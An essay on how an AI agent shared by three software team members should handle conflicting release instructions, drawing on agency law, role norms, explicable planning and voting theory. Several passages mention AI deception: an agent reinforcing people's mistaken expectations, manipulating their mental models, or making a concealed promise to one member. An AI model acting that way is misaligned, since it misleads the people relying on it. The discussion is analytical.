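
The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the American rules. Two or more people who appoint one agent for the same matter are coprincipals. An agent must follow all lawful instructions from the principal and from anyone the principal designates. If Ana, Ben and Chloe are coprincipals, and Ana orders a release while Ben orders a delay, the agent has a duty to follow both orders but cannot do so. The one-sentence rule on coprincipals doesn't rank them.

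An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wishes it to take an action. An agent that knows Ben objects can't reasonably believe that all three members wish it to release the fix. On this reading, a joint agent needs everyone's agreement before it acts, so any one member can block a release. That protects people from acts they never accepted, but it also means the release is blocked if Chloe can't be reached.

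The American Law Institute has a separate rule for an agent that acts for several principals in a transaction *between* them, such as the sale of a house from one to the other. The agent must deal fairly and in good faith with each, tell each that it also acts for the others, and tell each whatever it knows that would reasonably affect their judgement, unless they already know it or don't want to know. Ana and Ben aren't selling each other anything, but the agent failed in the way this rule is meant to prevent when, at two o'clock, it promised Ben a delay without mentioning its promise to Ana. The rule covers how the agent should treat them, but not which of them should prevail.

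Lawyers who act for two clients at once often plan for conflicts between them. *Materials for PLR Presentation*, by Matthews and Rossi, includes a sample letter for such clients. In it, the lawyer warns them that anything one client reveals may reach the other. If their interests differ, the lawyer will tell them both and discuss whether to continue, and may have to stop acting for one or both. A lawyer can withdraw because the clients can find other lawyers, but if a shared agent withdrew on Friday evening, the fix would stay where it is.

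### When the client is an organisation

By contrast, a lawyer employed by an organisation represents the organisation "acting through its duly authorized constituents", under Rule 1.13 of the American Bar Association's model rules (reprinted in Matthews and Rossi). These constituents include directors, officers, employees and shareholders, who speak for the client but are not themselves the client.

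Under the comments to the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client*, a lawyer must ordinarily accept the decisions constituents make for the organisation, even if they seem unwise or carry serious risk. But if a constituent is breaking a legal duty to the organisation, or breaking the law in a way that others could blame on it, and substantial injury to the organisation is likely, the lawyer normally refers the matter to a higher authority, and if necessary to the highest one. Sometimes asking the person to reconsider is enough, for instance if they innocently misunderstood the law.

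When an employee's interests conflict with the organisation's, the lawyer must also explain who the client is. Matthews and Rossi give a script for this, known as an *Upjohn* warning after a 1981 Supreme Court case. The lawyer tells the employee that the lawyer acts only for the company, and that the company may decide to reveal what the employee says.

The same structure could work for a shared agent. Its principal would be the team or the employer, and Ana, Ben and Chloe, treated earlier as principals themselves, would instruct it only on the team's behalf. The agent would identify who may decide the question for the team and follow that person, and would no longer have to compare three people's claims to its loyalty.

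The view is attractive because it explains why the agent shouldn't favour Ana just for using it most, and why the agent can follow a decision it thinks is mistaken. If the team has put Chloe in charge of weekend releases, the agent should wait when she says to wait, and Ana can take the matter up with the team. If the agent disagreed with Chloe, it would normally just say so. It would go to the head of engineering only over something serious, not over one failing minor test.

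It also helps with the two promises. When the agent told Ben that it would hold the fix, it was speaking for the team, and someone with authority over releases may be able to change the team's plan. The agent would still owe Ben a warning or help with his wasted morning, but what it told him in a private chat couldn't override that person's decision.

Members may like the arrangement less once they see how it affects them. Suppose Ben tells the agent in a private chat that he broke the test himself and would rather nobody knew. If the agent works for the team, it may not keep this to itself. The *Upjohn* warning suggests telling Ben so before he confides in the agent, because people easily assume that a helpful assistant works for them personally.

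### A team that has no way to decide

The organisation can be the principal only if somebody can speak for it. In a company, somebody usually can, because shareholders delegate authority to a board of directors, which delegates it to officers (Rasmusen 2004). If Ana, Ben and Chloe work for a company, a chain like this gives authority over the decision to one of them or to a manager above them, even if the agent can't reach that manager on a Friday evening.

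The three might instead be friends who maintain the software together, with no employer, leader or rule about releases. The North Carolina State Bar applies the duties in Rule 1.13 to unincorporated associations too, but a lawyer for such a group still needs an authorised person to take direction from. Telling the agent to "do what the team decides" doesn't help when the team has no way of deciding. It may even do harm, because Ana is the only one messaging the agent at eight o'clock, and it could easily come to treat what she says as the team's decision.

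The agent could look for a procedure in the friends' past decisions. If Chloe has approved every risky release for two years and nobody has objected, the others have probably given her that authority without writing it down. The single release in March is much weaker evidence of an agreement.

Business partners act as each other's agents, as Rasmusen notes, so any of them may deal with outsiders for the firm. When they disagree, the fallback in the Uniform Partnership Act (1997) is that a majority settles ordinary matters, but anything outside the ordinary course of business needs everyone's consent. Under this rule, Ben and Chloe would outvote Ana on whether to release on Friday night. But if releasing with a failing test is out of the ordinary, each of the three has a veto, so again someone must decide whether the matter is ordinary. The three friends also never agreed to this procedure.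 Lawmakers chose it for partnerships, and courts can apply it because they have authority over partners, but a software agent has no such authority over its users.

The cautious alternative is to treat the three as coprincipals, so that the agent acts only when they all agree. This is easy to apply, but it favours Chloe, who wants things left as they are. If the bug were deleting customers' files, few people would think her absence should decide the matter.

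So the view that the team is the principal works when the team has a decision procedure. When the team has none, the view shows that one is missing but doesn't provide it.

### Norms that the members could agree on

An agent could instead follow standards that belong to its role. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role rather than aim to satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. In their view, the people affected should negotiate those norms. A self-driving car, for instance, follows the rules of the road even when its passenger is in a hurry. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that what it means to assist several people with conflicting values is far less obvious than what it means to assist one.

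The proposal is meant for society as a whole, but it is easy to try on a small team. The demanding version of the test requires norms to be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. "Release whenever a customer is waiting" fails because Chloe could reasonably refuse to answer for changes made while she is out of reach. "Never release at a weekend" also fails, because Ana could point to a customer whose system has stopped working. A rule that works better is "Release with a minor failing test only if someone who can undo the release is available, and otherwise hold the fix and tell whoever asked for it straight away."

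Under this rule the agent would need to know on Friday whether Ben can undo a release. If he can, and is willing to be on call, the fix goes out that night. If not, Ana finds out early enough to warn her customer. Whether Ben can undo a release may matter more to Chloe than who gives the order, but an agent that went by rank or task ownership would not have asked about it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people will agree more easily on norms than on a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences. That seems plausible for this team. Ana and Chloe would probably never agree on how many of Chloe's quiet weekends are worth one kept promise, but both could accept a rule about who must be on call.

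They also suggest that when people have not agreed, an AI system could follow the norms those people *would* agree on if they negotiated. This saves the time and effort of real negotiations and covers situations that nobody foresaw. If a system hardly affects anyone else, each party could have its own. Neither suggestion fully solves the friends' problem. Separate agents wouldn't help, because a release affects all three friends whichever agent carries it out.

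A different weakness of hypothetical agreement is that people could often agree on more than one rule. The friends might equally accept "Hold until every test passes, then release if someone is on call." Ana would prefer the earlier rule and Ben this one, and nobody could call either unreasonable. If the agent picks one and reports it as what the team would have agreed to, the agent has made the decision itself. It may also be wrong about what they would accept, and Chloe can't correct it from the mountains.

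A decision by someone with authority should usually override the agent's guess about what the team would have agreed to. If the team has given Ana authority over releases and she orders one on Friday, the agent can remind her that Chloe is away, but it shouldn't refuse because it thinks the team would have agreed on a different rule. A supporter of role norms could object that this lets the person with authority shift burdens onto someone else, and Chloe might well agree. The objection is strongest when the burden is serious or when the person who bears it had no part in granting the authority.

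Ana's customer is in that position. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, where an AI system is consistent with its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it is consistent with the goals of society at large and so accounts for its effects on others. An agent could serve the whole team's goals perfectly and still send a customer software that loses their data. Rule 1.13 wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a lawyer's duty to refer a matter upwards depends on a breach of duty or law and on likely injury to the *organisation*. A norm that the customer could also accept, such as telling them about a known failure before they install the fix, would protect them no matter who on the team has authority.

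Within the team, role norms are most useful in cases the organisational view doesn't cover. The friends have no procedure on Friday, so the agent has to act on a rule it thinks they could all accept, and it should tell them which rule it used. When Chloe is back on Monday, it can ask all three to accept the rule, change it, or name someone who decides.

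## Acting when observers will be surprised by different things

To surprise people as little as possible, an agent needs a measure of surprise. Researchers in automated planning, the part of AI that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal, have developed one for a single observer. Extending it to Ana, Ben and Chloe is mostly arithmetic, but different ways of combining their surprise favour different actions.

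### Planning around one observer

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, describe a self-driving car that changes lanes in sharp, calculated moves. The car's sensors and steering may make this perfectly sensible, but a passenger who credits it with ordinary human driving skills will find it reckless. In *explicable planning*, the agent gives up some efficiency to act more as the observer expects. The method has five steps:

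1. Write down the agent's own model, M_R, which lists the actions it can take and what each one requires, changes and costs.
2. Write down the observer's model of the agent, M_H, which may differ from M_R on any of these points.
3. Find the expected plan, π_H, which is the cheapest way to reach the goal according to M_H.
4. For each plan π that the agent could really carry out, measure its distance δ(π, π_H) from the expected plan.
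5. Choose the plan with the lowest sum of cost and weighted distance.

In symbols, the chosen plan π* is

π* = arg min_π [ c(π) + λ · δ(π, π_H) ]

Here "arg min" picks the plan π that makes the bracket smallest, and c(π) is the cost of that plan in M_R. The weight λ sets how much extra cost the agent will accept to bring its plan one unit closer to the expected one. If λ is zero, the agent ignores the observer, and if λ is very large, it follows the expected plan as closely as it can, almost regardless of cost. Kulkarni and colleagues add the two terms without a weight, which is the same as setting λ to 1. The closer a plan is to the expected one, the higher its *explicability*. The agent still needs its own model, because the observer may expect a plan that is impossible or has an extremely high cost.

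One way to measure the distance between two plans is to divide the number of actions they share by the number of distinct actions across both, then subtract the result from 1. If the agent plans to run the tests, release the fix and notify the customer, while Ben expects it to run the tests, wait for a repair and release the fix, the plans share two of four distinct actions and the distance is 0.5. This measure ignores order, which can matter a great deal. For example, the distance is 0 between a car's plan to signal before changing lanes and a plan to signal afterward. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore add two more distances. One compares how earlier actions make later ones possible, and the other compares the situations each plan passes through. A statistical model then learns from people's ratings how to combine the three distances.

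That model was trained on labels from twenty licensed drivers, who watched simulated drives and marked each of the car's actions as explicable or not. On all 13 new problems, ten raters gave the method's plans higher scores than the most efficient plans, and in seven of them the higher-rated plan was less efficient. In a second test, a delivery robot made extra trips to avoid carrying a drink on the same tray as electronics, and nine raters again found the less efficient plans more explicable.

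The car study already had several observers who disagreed. The researchers asked the twenty drivers eight questions about how the car should behave and built a single M_H from the majority answers. The drivers were split on two questions. On one, eleven of the twenty thought that the car need not signal whenever it starts to swerve from the centre of its lane. The researchers left both questions out of the model, which is a reasonable way to describe a typical driver but doesn't help on Friday, when only the disputed question matters.

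The method also assumes that the agent already has M_H. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic for robots that assist people, because those people would have to spell out everything they believe. It instead uses a language model to infer from a person's question where their beliefs and the robot's differ. Some people may have no detailed expectation to infer, which would leave the agent with no expected plan to stay close to. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of people trying out current AI agents, users generally didn't know what to expect when they sent a prompt.

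### Adding up three people's surprise

With three members there are three models of the agent and three expected plans. Write s_A, s_B and s_C for the distance between a plan and the ones that Ana, Ben and Chloe expect. The agent can put any of the following in place of the single distance in the formula:

- the total, s_A + s_B + s_C
- the worst case, which is the largest of the three
- a weighted total, w_A s_A + w_B s_B + w_C s_C, where each weight w reflects what that member stands to lose from a surprise

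The surprise scores below are invented, and 0 means the member fully expected the action. In practice, an agent could estimate them from ratings like those in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), where 33 people rated their surprise at a household robot from 1 to 5. Chloe is less surprised by a late release on Friday than by one on Saturday, when the rule she believes in would plainly apply. For simplicity, all four actions take the agent the same effort and λ is 1.

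| Action | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Worst case | Total if Chloe counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release tonight | 0 | 6 | 3 | **9** | 6 | 12 |
| Hold until the test passes | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Wait until Monday | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | **10** |
| Release to a few users | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | **4** | 16 |

Releasing tonight has the best total, and releasing to a few users has the best worst case. If Chloe counts double, because she is responsible for the running system and can't intervene from the mountains, the agent should wait until Monday. If Ben counts double instead, holding wins with 12.

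An agent that minimizes total surprise will never choose the partial release, however it weights the three people. An average of the other three rows, with 40% of the first, 40% of the second and 20% of the third, gives Ana 3.4, Ben 3.4 and Chloe 3.6, all below the 4 that each gets from the partial release. The average therefore has a lower total under any weights, and at least one of the three actions must do as well as their average. An agent that minimizes the largest surprise to any one person will choose the partial release.

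Each rule has a weakness. Minimizing total surprise can put nearly all of it on one person, and if Ben's habits are unusual, that may be Ben every week. Minimizing the worst case prevents this, but it gives a lot of power to whoever is most easily surprised, and here it picks an action that nobody predicted. Surprise matters on Friday because people have made plans around their predictions. Weighting by stakes accounts for this, but the agent often won't know about those plans. A single weight per person is also crude, since Ana loses a lot from a late release and nothing from an early one.

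All three rules treat Ben's 6 as twice Chloe's 3, although two people may use the same scale differently. Most ways of combining people's opinions have this problem. The rules also leave out what the members want, so they could miss an option like the customer-only release.

### Changing the expectation instead

The agent can also keep its plan and change what the observer expects. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) gives the example of a Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arms and lower its body before it moves. A person who doesn't know this will wonder why it is crouching. If the robot tells them about the requirement, crouching becomes part of the plan they would expect.

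Explanation in this sense is *model reconciliation*. The agent looks for a set of corrections, E, that would make its plan the best one under the observer's model once the observer accepts them. It usually looks for the smallest set, so it doesn't have to mention every difference between the two models. If the agent's rules treat a minor test failure as a warning, Ben needs to hear about that rule but not about how the agent numbers its releases.

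Suppose we count the agent's effort and Ben's time for a message to him as 2 points, and the message cuts his surprise at a release tonight from 6 to 1. The scores for releasing tonight become 0, 1 and 3, which total 4, or 6 with the message included, so releasing tonight now wins by more than before.

The worst-case result depends on who bears the 2-point burden of releasing tonight. The largest remaining surprise is Chloe's 3. If the whole team bears the burden, releasing tonight scores 5 and the partial release still wins with 4. If only Ben bears it, by giving up his evening, his score becomes 3, the same as Chloe's, and releasing tonight wins with 3.

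The message also changes the result when Chloe counts double. Releasing tonight now scores 0 + 1 + 6 + 2 = 9, which is lower than the 10 for waiting until Monday, so the agent releases tonight. Each option would surprise Chloe as much as before, but the agent no longer does what she predicted because Ben has read a message.

That comparison is unfair, though, because the agent could also explain a Monday release. If sending one message each to Ana and Ben added 4 to the score but cut each person's surprise at waiting from 5 to 1, waiting would score 1 + 1 + 0 + 4 = 6. This ties with releasing tonight on the plain total and beats it if Chloe counts double. Waiting is also the only one of the four actions that doesn't surprise Chloe, the only member the agent can't reach. This is a good reason to do what the unreachable person expects and explain it to the others, at least when waiting does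 no serious harm.

### What explaining saves

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, put conforming and explaining into one formula. The agent minimises

|E| + α · (extra cost of the plan)

where |E| is the number of corrections in the explanation, the extra cost is measured against the agent's cheapest plan, and α sets how much the agent minds that cost. The plan must also be the best one in the observer's corrected model. A high α leads to cheap plans with long explanations, and a low α leads to plans that need little explaining. A robot in a collapsed building with a poor radio link might do better with the second kind.

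*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested these ideas on people. In the first of two studies, 22 participants explained a robot's route to a teammate with an outdated map. With no limit on length, they mostly listed every difference between the maps, but when the researchers asked for as little information as necessary, most gave something like the minimal explanation. Participants were more confident that such corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some added notes of their own.

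In the second study, 27 participants looked at routes on 12 maps and judged whether each was the best available. They could ask for an explanation for a small point deduction, and those who did mostly judged correctly. They asked considerably less often when the route already matched their map, but still about a third of the time. The researchers suspect that the scoring made people cautious.

The robot's routes were much less efficient when they matched people's maps. Its own best routes had an average route cost of 5.5 and needed about 2.5 corrections. Routes that partly matched people's expectations averaged 8.5 and needed one correction, and fully expected routes averaged 16. The exact ratio depends on the maps, but a couple of sentences of explanation can clearly take much less effort than a detour. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still treats this line of work as evidence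 that model reconciliation is a natural way to explain simple plans. A release with a customer waiting is a harder test, because Ben may fully understand the agent's rule and still object to it.

### One explanation for several people

Ana, Ben and Chloe hold different mistaken beliefs, so the agent could write each of them a separate message. In *Explanations as Model Reconciliation: A Multi-Agent Perspective* (2017), Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati warn that separate explanations may be inconsistent, which could confuse a team and reduce the team's trust in the robot. For example, the agent might tell Ben that minor tests only produce warnings and tell Ana that it made an exception for her customer. When Ana and Ben compare these messages, they will disagree about what happens next Friday.

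Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, look for a single explanation that works for everyone. In their example, a rescue robot must collect tools from a teammate inside a damaged building and then survey a room, while a commander watches from outside. The commander wrongly thinks that one blocked corridor is open and one open corridor is blocked. The teammate makes the same two mistakes and also thinks that a third corridor is blocked when it is open. As a result, they expect different routes and meeting places, and the robot's best plan matches neither expectation. Three corrections make the plan sensible to both people, though the commander needs only two of them.

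To find such an explanation, the method first merges everyone's models, treating beliefs they all share as certain and beliefs only some hold as possible. It then builds two extreme models, a permissive one with every possible help and no possible obstacles, and a strict one with every possible obstacle and no possible help. If a plan works in the strict model, it works in all the models in between. If no other plan is better in the permissive model, none is better in the rest, since they offer fewer options. The agent therefore has to check only these two models. With 16 possible models, this took 292 seconds, compared with 936 for handling each one separately, but with only two models it saved no time.

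The same method helps when the agent doesn't know what one person believes, because it can treat each possible belief as a separate listener. However, some of the explanation will cover things the person already knows. In one block-stacking problem, three of the six corrections concerned things the person might already have known. The agent can ask first, as in "Do you know that this corridor has collapsed?", and skip what it doesn't need to explain. This shortened the explanation in seven of the 15 test problems, each time by one item, and usually required at least one question. For a quick message on a Friday evening, including one redundant sentence is probably better than questioning three people.

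Changing an agent's environment is sometimes easier than explaining its behavior. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a restaurant where diners expect a robot waiter to pass between two tables, which it can't do. Adding two barriers would lead diners to expect the longer route instead. Similarly, a shared calendar could show when an agent may release software, and everyone could check it before promising anything to a customer or leaving on a trip. But too many restrictions would stop the agent from being useful. The paper notes that a robot in a cage is perfectly explicable but achieves nothing, and a ban on all releases would have much the same effect.

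### Movements that several people can read

Robots that move among people face a version of this problem, often with no time to exchange messages. Robotics researchers distinguish *predictable* motion, which someone who already knows the goal would expect, from *legible* motion, which lets an observer work out the goal early. To reach legibly for the left-hand cup, a robot might swing its arm wide to the left so that an observer can rule out the other cups.

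Faria, Silva and colleagues (2017), in *Me and You Together*, had a robot pour water for 33 people in groups of three. Each person had to work out whose cup the robot was heading for. In pilot tests, wide legible movements had confused people when the cups were less than 50 cm apart, so the researchers added a hybrid that chose between legible and predictable motion based on the cups' positions.

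| Motion | Median time to realise "it's coming to me" | Median time to realise "it's going to someone else" | Movements that caused confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 2.63 s | 2.66 s | 6 of 33 |
| Legible | 3.00 s | 1.59 s | 1 of 33 |
| Hybrid | 1.70 s | 1.11 s | 0 of 33 |

The hybrid was significantly faster on both measures, although the difference in confused movements could be due to chance. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2021), in *Understanding Robots*, later built a motion model meant to be clear to everyone in a group. In the water task, one movement can serve all three people because they all want to know whose turn it is. Team members who have already planned around different answers are harder to satisfy.

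People also see different parts of what a robot does. Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022), in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, showed 300 people videos of a robot waiter from five seats at the same restaurant table. Participants moved a slider to show whether they thought the robot was coming to them. From the seat with the worst view, the robot was visible about 44% of the time on a path designed for that seat, less than 30% on a path designed for a seat with a view of the whole room, and 25% on a path that ignored where people were looking. Diners with a partial view guessed correctly for longer when the path was designed for their own seat, but did less well when it was designed for a neighbour's. A diner's view mattered more than how close they sat to the person the path was designed for.

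A shared software agent has the same problem with its communication channels. If it marked the fix as "ready for release" in the test system at five o'clock, Ben would have a clear early sign, but Ana may never look there and Chloe won't see it until Monday.

*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that handles several observers at once. It scores a path's legibility for each observer, using only the part of the path that the observer can see and counting early clarity most. Each friendly observer has a weight between 0 and 1, and the planner maximises the weighted sum. Hostile observers have negative weights, and for them the planner rewards paths that hide the goal or suggest a false one. A team like Ana's should not need the hostile case, but the method for friendly observers is again a weighted total. The planner can therefore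 choose a path that is unclear to one badly placed observer if that makes it clear enough to the others.

Being clear also takes effort. In a maze from *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), the observer can see only a few squares, so the agent returns to a visible one several times before going to its goal, to help the observer draw the right conclusion. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between clarity and effort that planners almost always have to make. A software agent might make the same extra effort by sending constant status messages, which people soon stop reading.

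### When avoiding surprise keeps people wrong

The main objection to explicable planning is that it rewards the agent for matching people's expectations even when those expectations are wrong. If the agent holds back releases every weekend to avoid surprising Chloe, each weekend without a release looks to her like more evidence for the rule she imagines. She is never surprised, so she grows more confident in a wrong model of the agent. When a bug starts deleting customers' files one Saturday and the agent releases a fix at once, she is less prepared than if it had surprised her in a small way months before.

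The damage can spread when a team has several members. An agent that releases early for Ana one week and waits for Chloe the next may confirm two incompatible models without either of them noticing. The method's developers also see the danger. Kulkarni and colleagues (2016) mention, as an extreme possibility, an agent that deceives people by reinforcing their wrong expectations. In their book on explainable AI, Sreedharan and colleagues warn that an agent able to manipulate people's mental models could also lie to them.

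The usual reply is that the agent can count future surprises as well as today's, and correct people's models as it goes. Suppose that each weekend there is a one-in-ten chance of an emergency release that would surprise Chloe by 10 points. Leaving her model uncorrected then lowers the score by an average of 1 point a weekend, so an explanation that prevents the surprise but carries a 2-point penalty breaks even after two weekends. The correction can also be gradual. Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) describe a hypothetical robot whose software update allows new manoeuvres. It introduces only some of them at first and otherwise keeps to its old behaviour, so that its user can catch up without being startled.

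Language models may make this easier. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model keep track of what a user understands and misunderstands, and use this to help the user build a better picture of the model. With three people, the model would have to track what each of them misunderstands.

The reply works only if the agent does more than the basic formula requires. Minimising today's surprise gives the agent no reason to correct a false belief that fits today's plan, and a minimal explanation corrects only as much as the current plan requires. Chakraborti and colleagues' 2018 paper notes that a minimal explanation of one plan can become invalid after the agent explains another, and describes a longer kind of explanation that stays valid. A team that will share an agent for years should probably prefer the longer kind. For example,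 if the agent waits this weekend because it can't reach Chloe, it should tell her on Monday that no rule required it to wait.

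## Combining expectations by voting or averaging

Adding up surprise scores is an aggregation rule, a procedure that combines several people's beliefs or preferences into one. If such a rule could give the agent a single expectation for the whole team, the agent could conform to it much as it would to one observer's. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of aggregation, includes many such rules, and proofs that each lacks some property people would want.

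### Voting on what to do

The agent could ask Ana, Ben and Chloe to rank the three actions they had in mind by which they want most. This would give it more reason to act on the result than a ranking by likelihood, which shows little more than how many people each action would surprise.

Based on the values given earlier, Ana's first choice is to release tonight, her second is to hold the release until the test passes, and her last is to wait until Monday. Ben ranks holding first, waiting second and releasing tonight last. Chloe ranks waiting first, holding second and releasing tonight last. The agent should hold, because holding beats each alternative by two votes to one. Ben and Chloe prefer it to releasing tonight, and Ana and Ben prefer it to waiting.

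But suppose that if there has to be a release while she is away, Chloe would rather have it on Friday night, when she can still turn back, than on Saturday. Her order of preference is now wait, release tonight, hold. Ana and Chloe prefer releasing tonight to holding, Ana and Ben prefer holding to waiting, and Ben and Chloe prefer waiting to releasing tonight. Whichever option the agent chooses, two of the three prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

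In a cycle, the order of the questions decides the result, because the option left out of the first vote wins the second. If the agent first asks the team to choose between releasing tonight and holding, and then puts the winner against waiting, it will end up waiting. It will end up releasing tonight or holding if it leaves that option for the second vote instead.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that a rule for ranking options might have to meet:

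1. It works for any combination of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a group ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
3. If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking agrees.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.
5. How the group ranks two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

With more than two options, no rule meets all five. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, draw the usual conclusion that a group must relax the fifth if it wants to avoid dictators and vetoes.

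An agent that writes the ballot for a Borda count can unintentionally change the outcome by adding options. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. Suppose Ben and Chloe prefer waiting until Monday to a release at eight tonight, and Ana prefers the release. With only these two options, waiting wins by two points to one. Now the agent adds releases at nine and at ten, which everyone ranks just below the release at eight. Ben and Chloe each give waiting 3 points and eight o'clock 2, while Ana gives eight o'clock 3 and waiting 0. Eight o'clock wins by 7 to 6, although nobody has changed their mind.

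An option can also lose votes to a near-duplicate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly between them, each floor gets 26% of the first choices, and the Indian restaurant gets the most with 48%.

The winner often depends on the voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues give 23 rankings of options A, B and C for which three well-known rules produce three different winners. C wins under the Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which drops the option with the fewest first places and counts again. B wins under ranked pairs, which resolves a cycle by ignoring its narrowest majority.

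People can also vote for something other than what they want. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this is nearly unavoidable. Bonifacio (2023), in *Trade-off between manipulability and dictatorial power*, states their theorem in a sentence: with more than two options and no limit on people's preferences, a rule that respects unanimity and never rewards a false ballot has to be a dictatorship. (Members can also mislead an agent that learns their goals from their behaviour, without any ballot.)

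Random rules are an exception, as *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2024) points out. If the agent drew one member's name and followed that person's ranking, nobody would gain by lying. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler method called a maximal lottery. It picks an option at random, with odds chosen so that no other lottery would beat it in a majority comparison on average. If one option beats all the others, it wins with certainty. In Chloe's cycle, each action would get a one-in-three chance. That is fair to everyone, but the agent would have to draw early and tell Ben the result so that he knew whether to set his alarm.

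### Two options, or preferences along one line

Neither theorem applies when there are only two options. A majority vote of three people then always produces a winner, and nobody can gain by voting against their own preference. But Friday's choice rarely starts with only two options, and whoever shortens the list has a lot of power, because each pair of actions in the cycle produces a different winner.

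The theorems also do not apply when the options lie along a single line and everyone's preferences follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears choosing the temperature of their shared porridge. Papa likes it hot, Mama likes it cold, and Baby likes it warm, with hot as second best. These preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each bear has a favourite temperature and likes the porridge less the further it gets from that temperature in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have such preferences, majority voting never produces a cycle and the median voter's favourite wins, which here is Baby's warm porridge.

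Ana, Ben and Chloe's original preferences fit this pattern when the options are ordered by release day. Ana wants Friday, Ben wants Saturday and Chloe wants Monday, so the median is Ben's Saturday. Once Chloe prefers Friday to Saturday, the preferences no longer fit, because her least favourite option is in the middle.

*Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) notes that Black's rule also gives people no reason to exaggerate. Suppose that at eight on Friday evening the agent asks how many hours it should wait. Ana says 0, Ben says 16 (noon on Saturday) and Chloe says 60 (eight on Monday morning). The average is just over 25 hours, or about twenty past nine on Saturday night, a time nobody asked for. If Chloe says 164 instead, the average becomes 60, which is what she wants. The median is 16 in both cases. Conitzer and colleagues make the same point about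 people who rate a model's responses. Someone who gives a response 0 instead of an honest 3 can lower the average but often can't change the median.

A team of four may have no single person at the median. It could add a fixed "phantom" vote that states its default, such as holding when in doubt. More seriously, the median ignores how much each person has at stake. Saturday, Ben's choice, wins even if a release that day could ruin Chloe's week and waiting would barely bother Ben. Arrow deliberately left out the strength of preferences because he saw no meaningful way to compare one person's with another's. A team that accepts such comparisons can use a weighted sum, but it has to agree on the weights.

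### Majorities that contradict each other

The agent could instead combine what the members believe about its rules, since their predictions follow from those beliefs. Ana and Chloe expect it to treat the failed test as minor. Ana and Ben expect it to allow releases on Friday night. All three accept that it will release tonight only if both conditions hold.

| | The failed test is minor | Friday night is allowed | It releases tonight |
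|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | no | yes | no |
| Chloe | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | **no** |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority's aren't, so the agent can't match the majority on every point. If it releases the fix, it goes against what two of the three people expect. If it waits, it has to treat either the test as serious or Friday releases as forbidden, and two of the three expect otherwise on each.

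Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge doubts only the contract, another doubts only the breach, and the third accepts both. Voting on the verdict clears the defendant, but voting on the two issues separately makes the defendant liable. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls the general problem the discursive dilemma.

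In their workplace example, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety guard. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can bear the loss. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three vote against the purchase, even though a majority accepts each one. In a case like this, an agent that decided what to do based on the majority's view of each of its rules could surprise every member.

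List and Pettit proved that changing the voting threshold doesn't solve the problem. They considered procedures that accept any consistent and complete set of individual judgments, give no member special weight, and treat every question by the same standard. When a group has to judge two propositions and whether both are true, no such procedure always produces group judgments that are complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them. The result resembles Arrow's, but a companion paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments*, explains that neither theorem is a trivial consequence of the other.

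A group has to give something up, and List and Pettit describe four practical ways to do it.

The members' views could converge. If the members of an odd-numbered group can stand in a single row so that, on every question, all the yeses are on one side and all the noes on the other, the majority's views will be consistent. For the Friday release, one change of mind would be enough, but the outcome depends on who changes their mind. If Ben decides the test is minor, the majority will expect a release. If Ana decides that releasing on Friday is forbidden, the majority will expect the agent to wait.

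They could name someone to decide, perhaps only when the majorities conflict, and allow the others to appeal. Company directors have roughly this role. This arrangement treats the members unequally, but on Friday their responsibilities aren't equal anyway.

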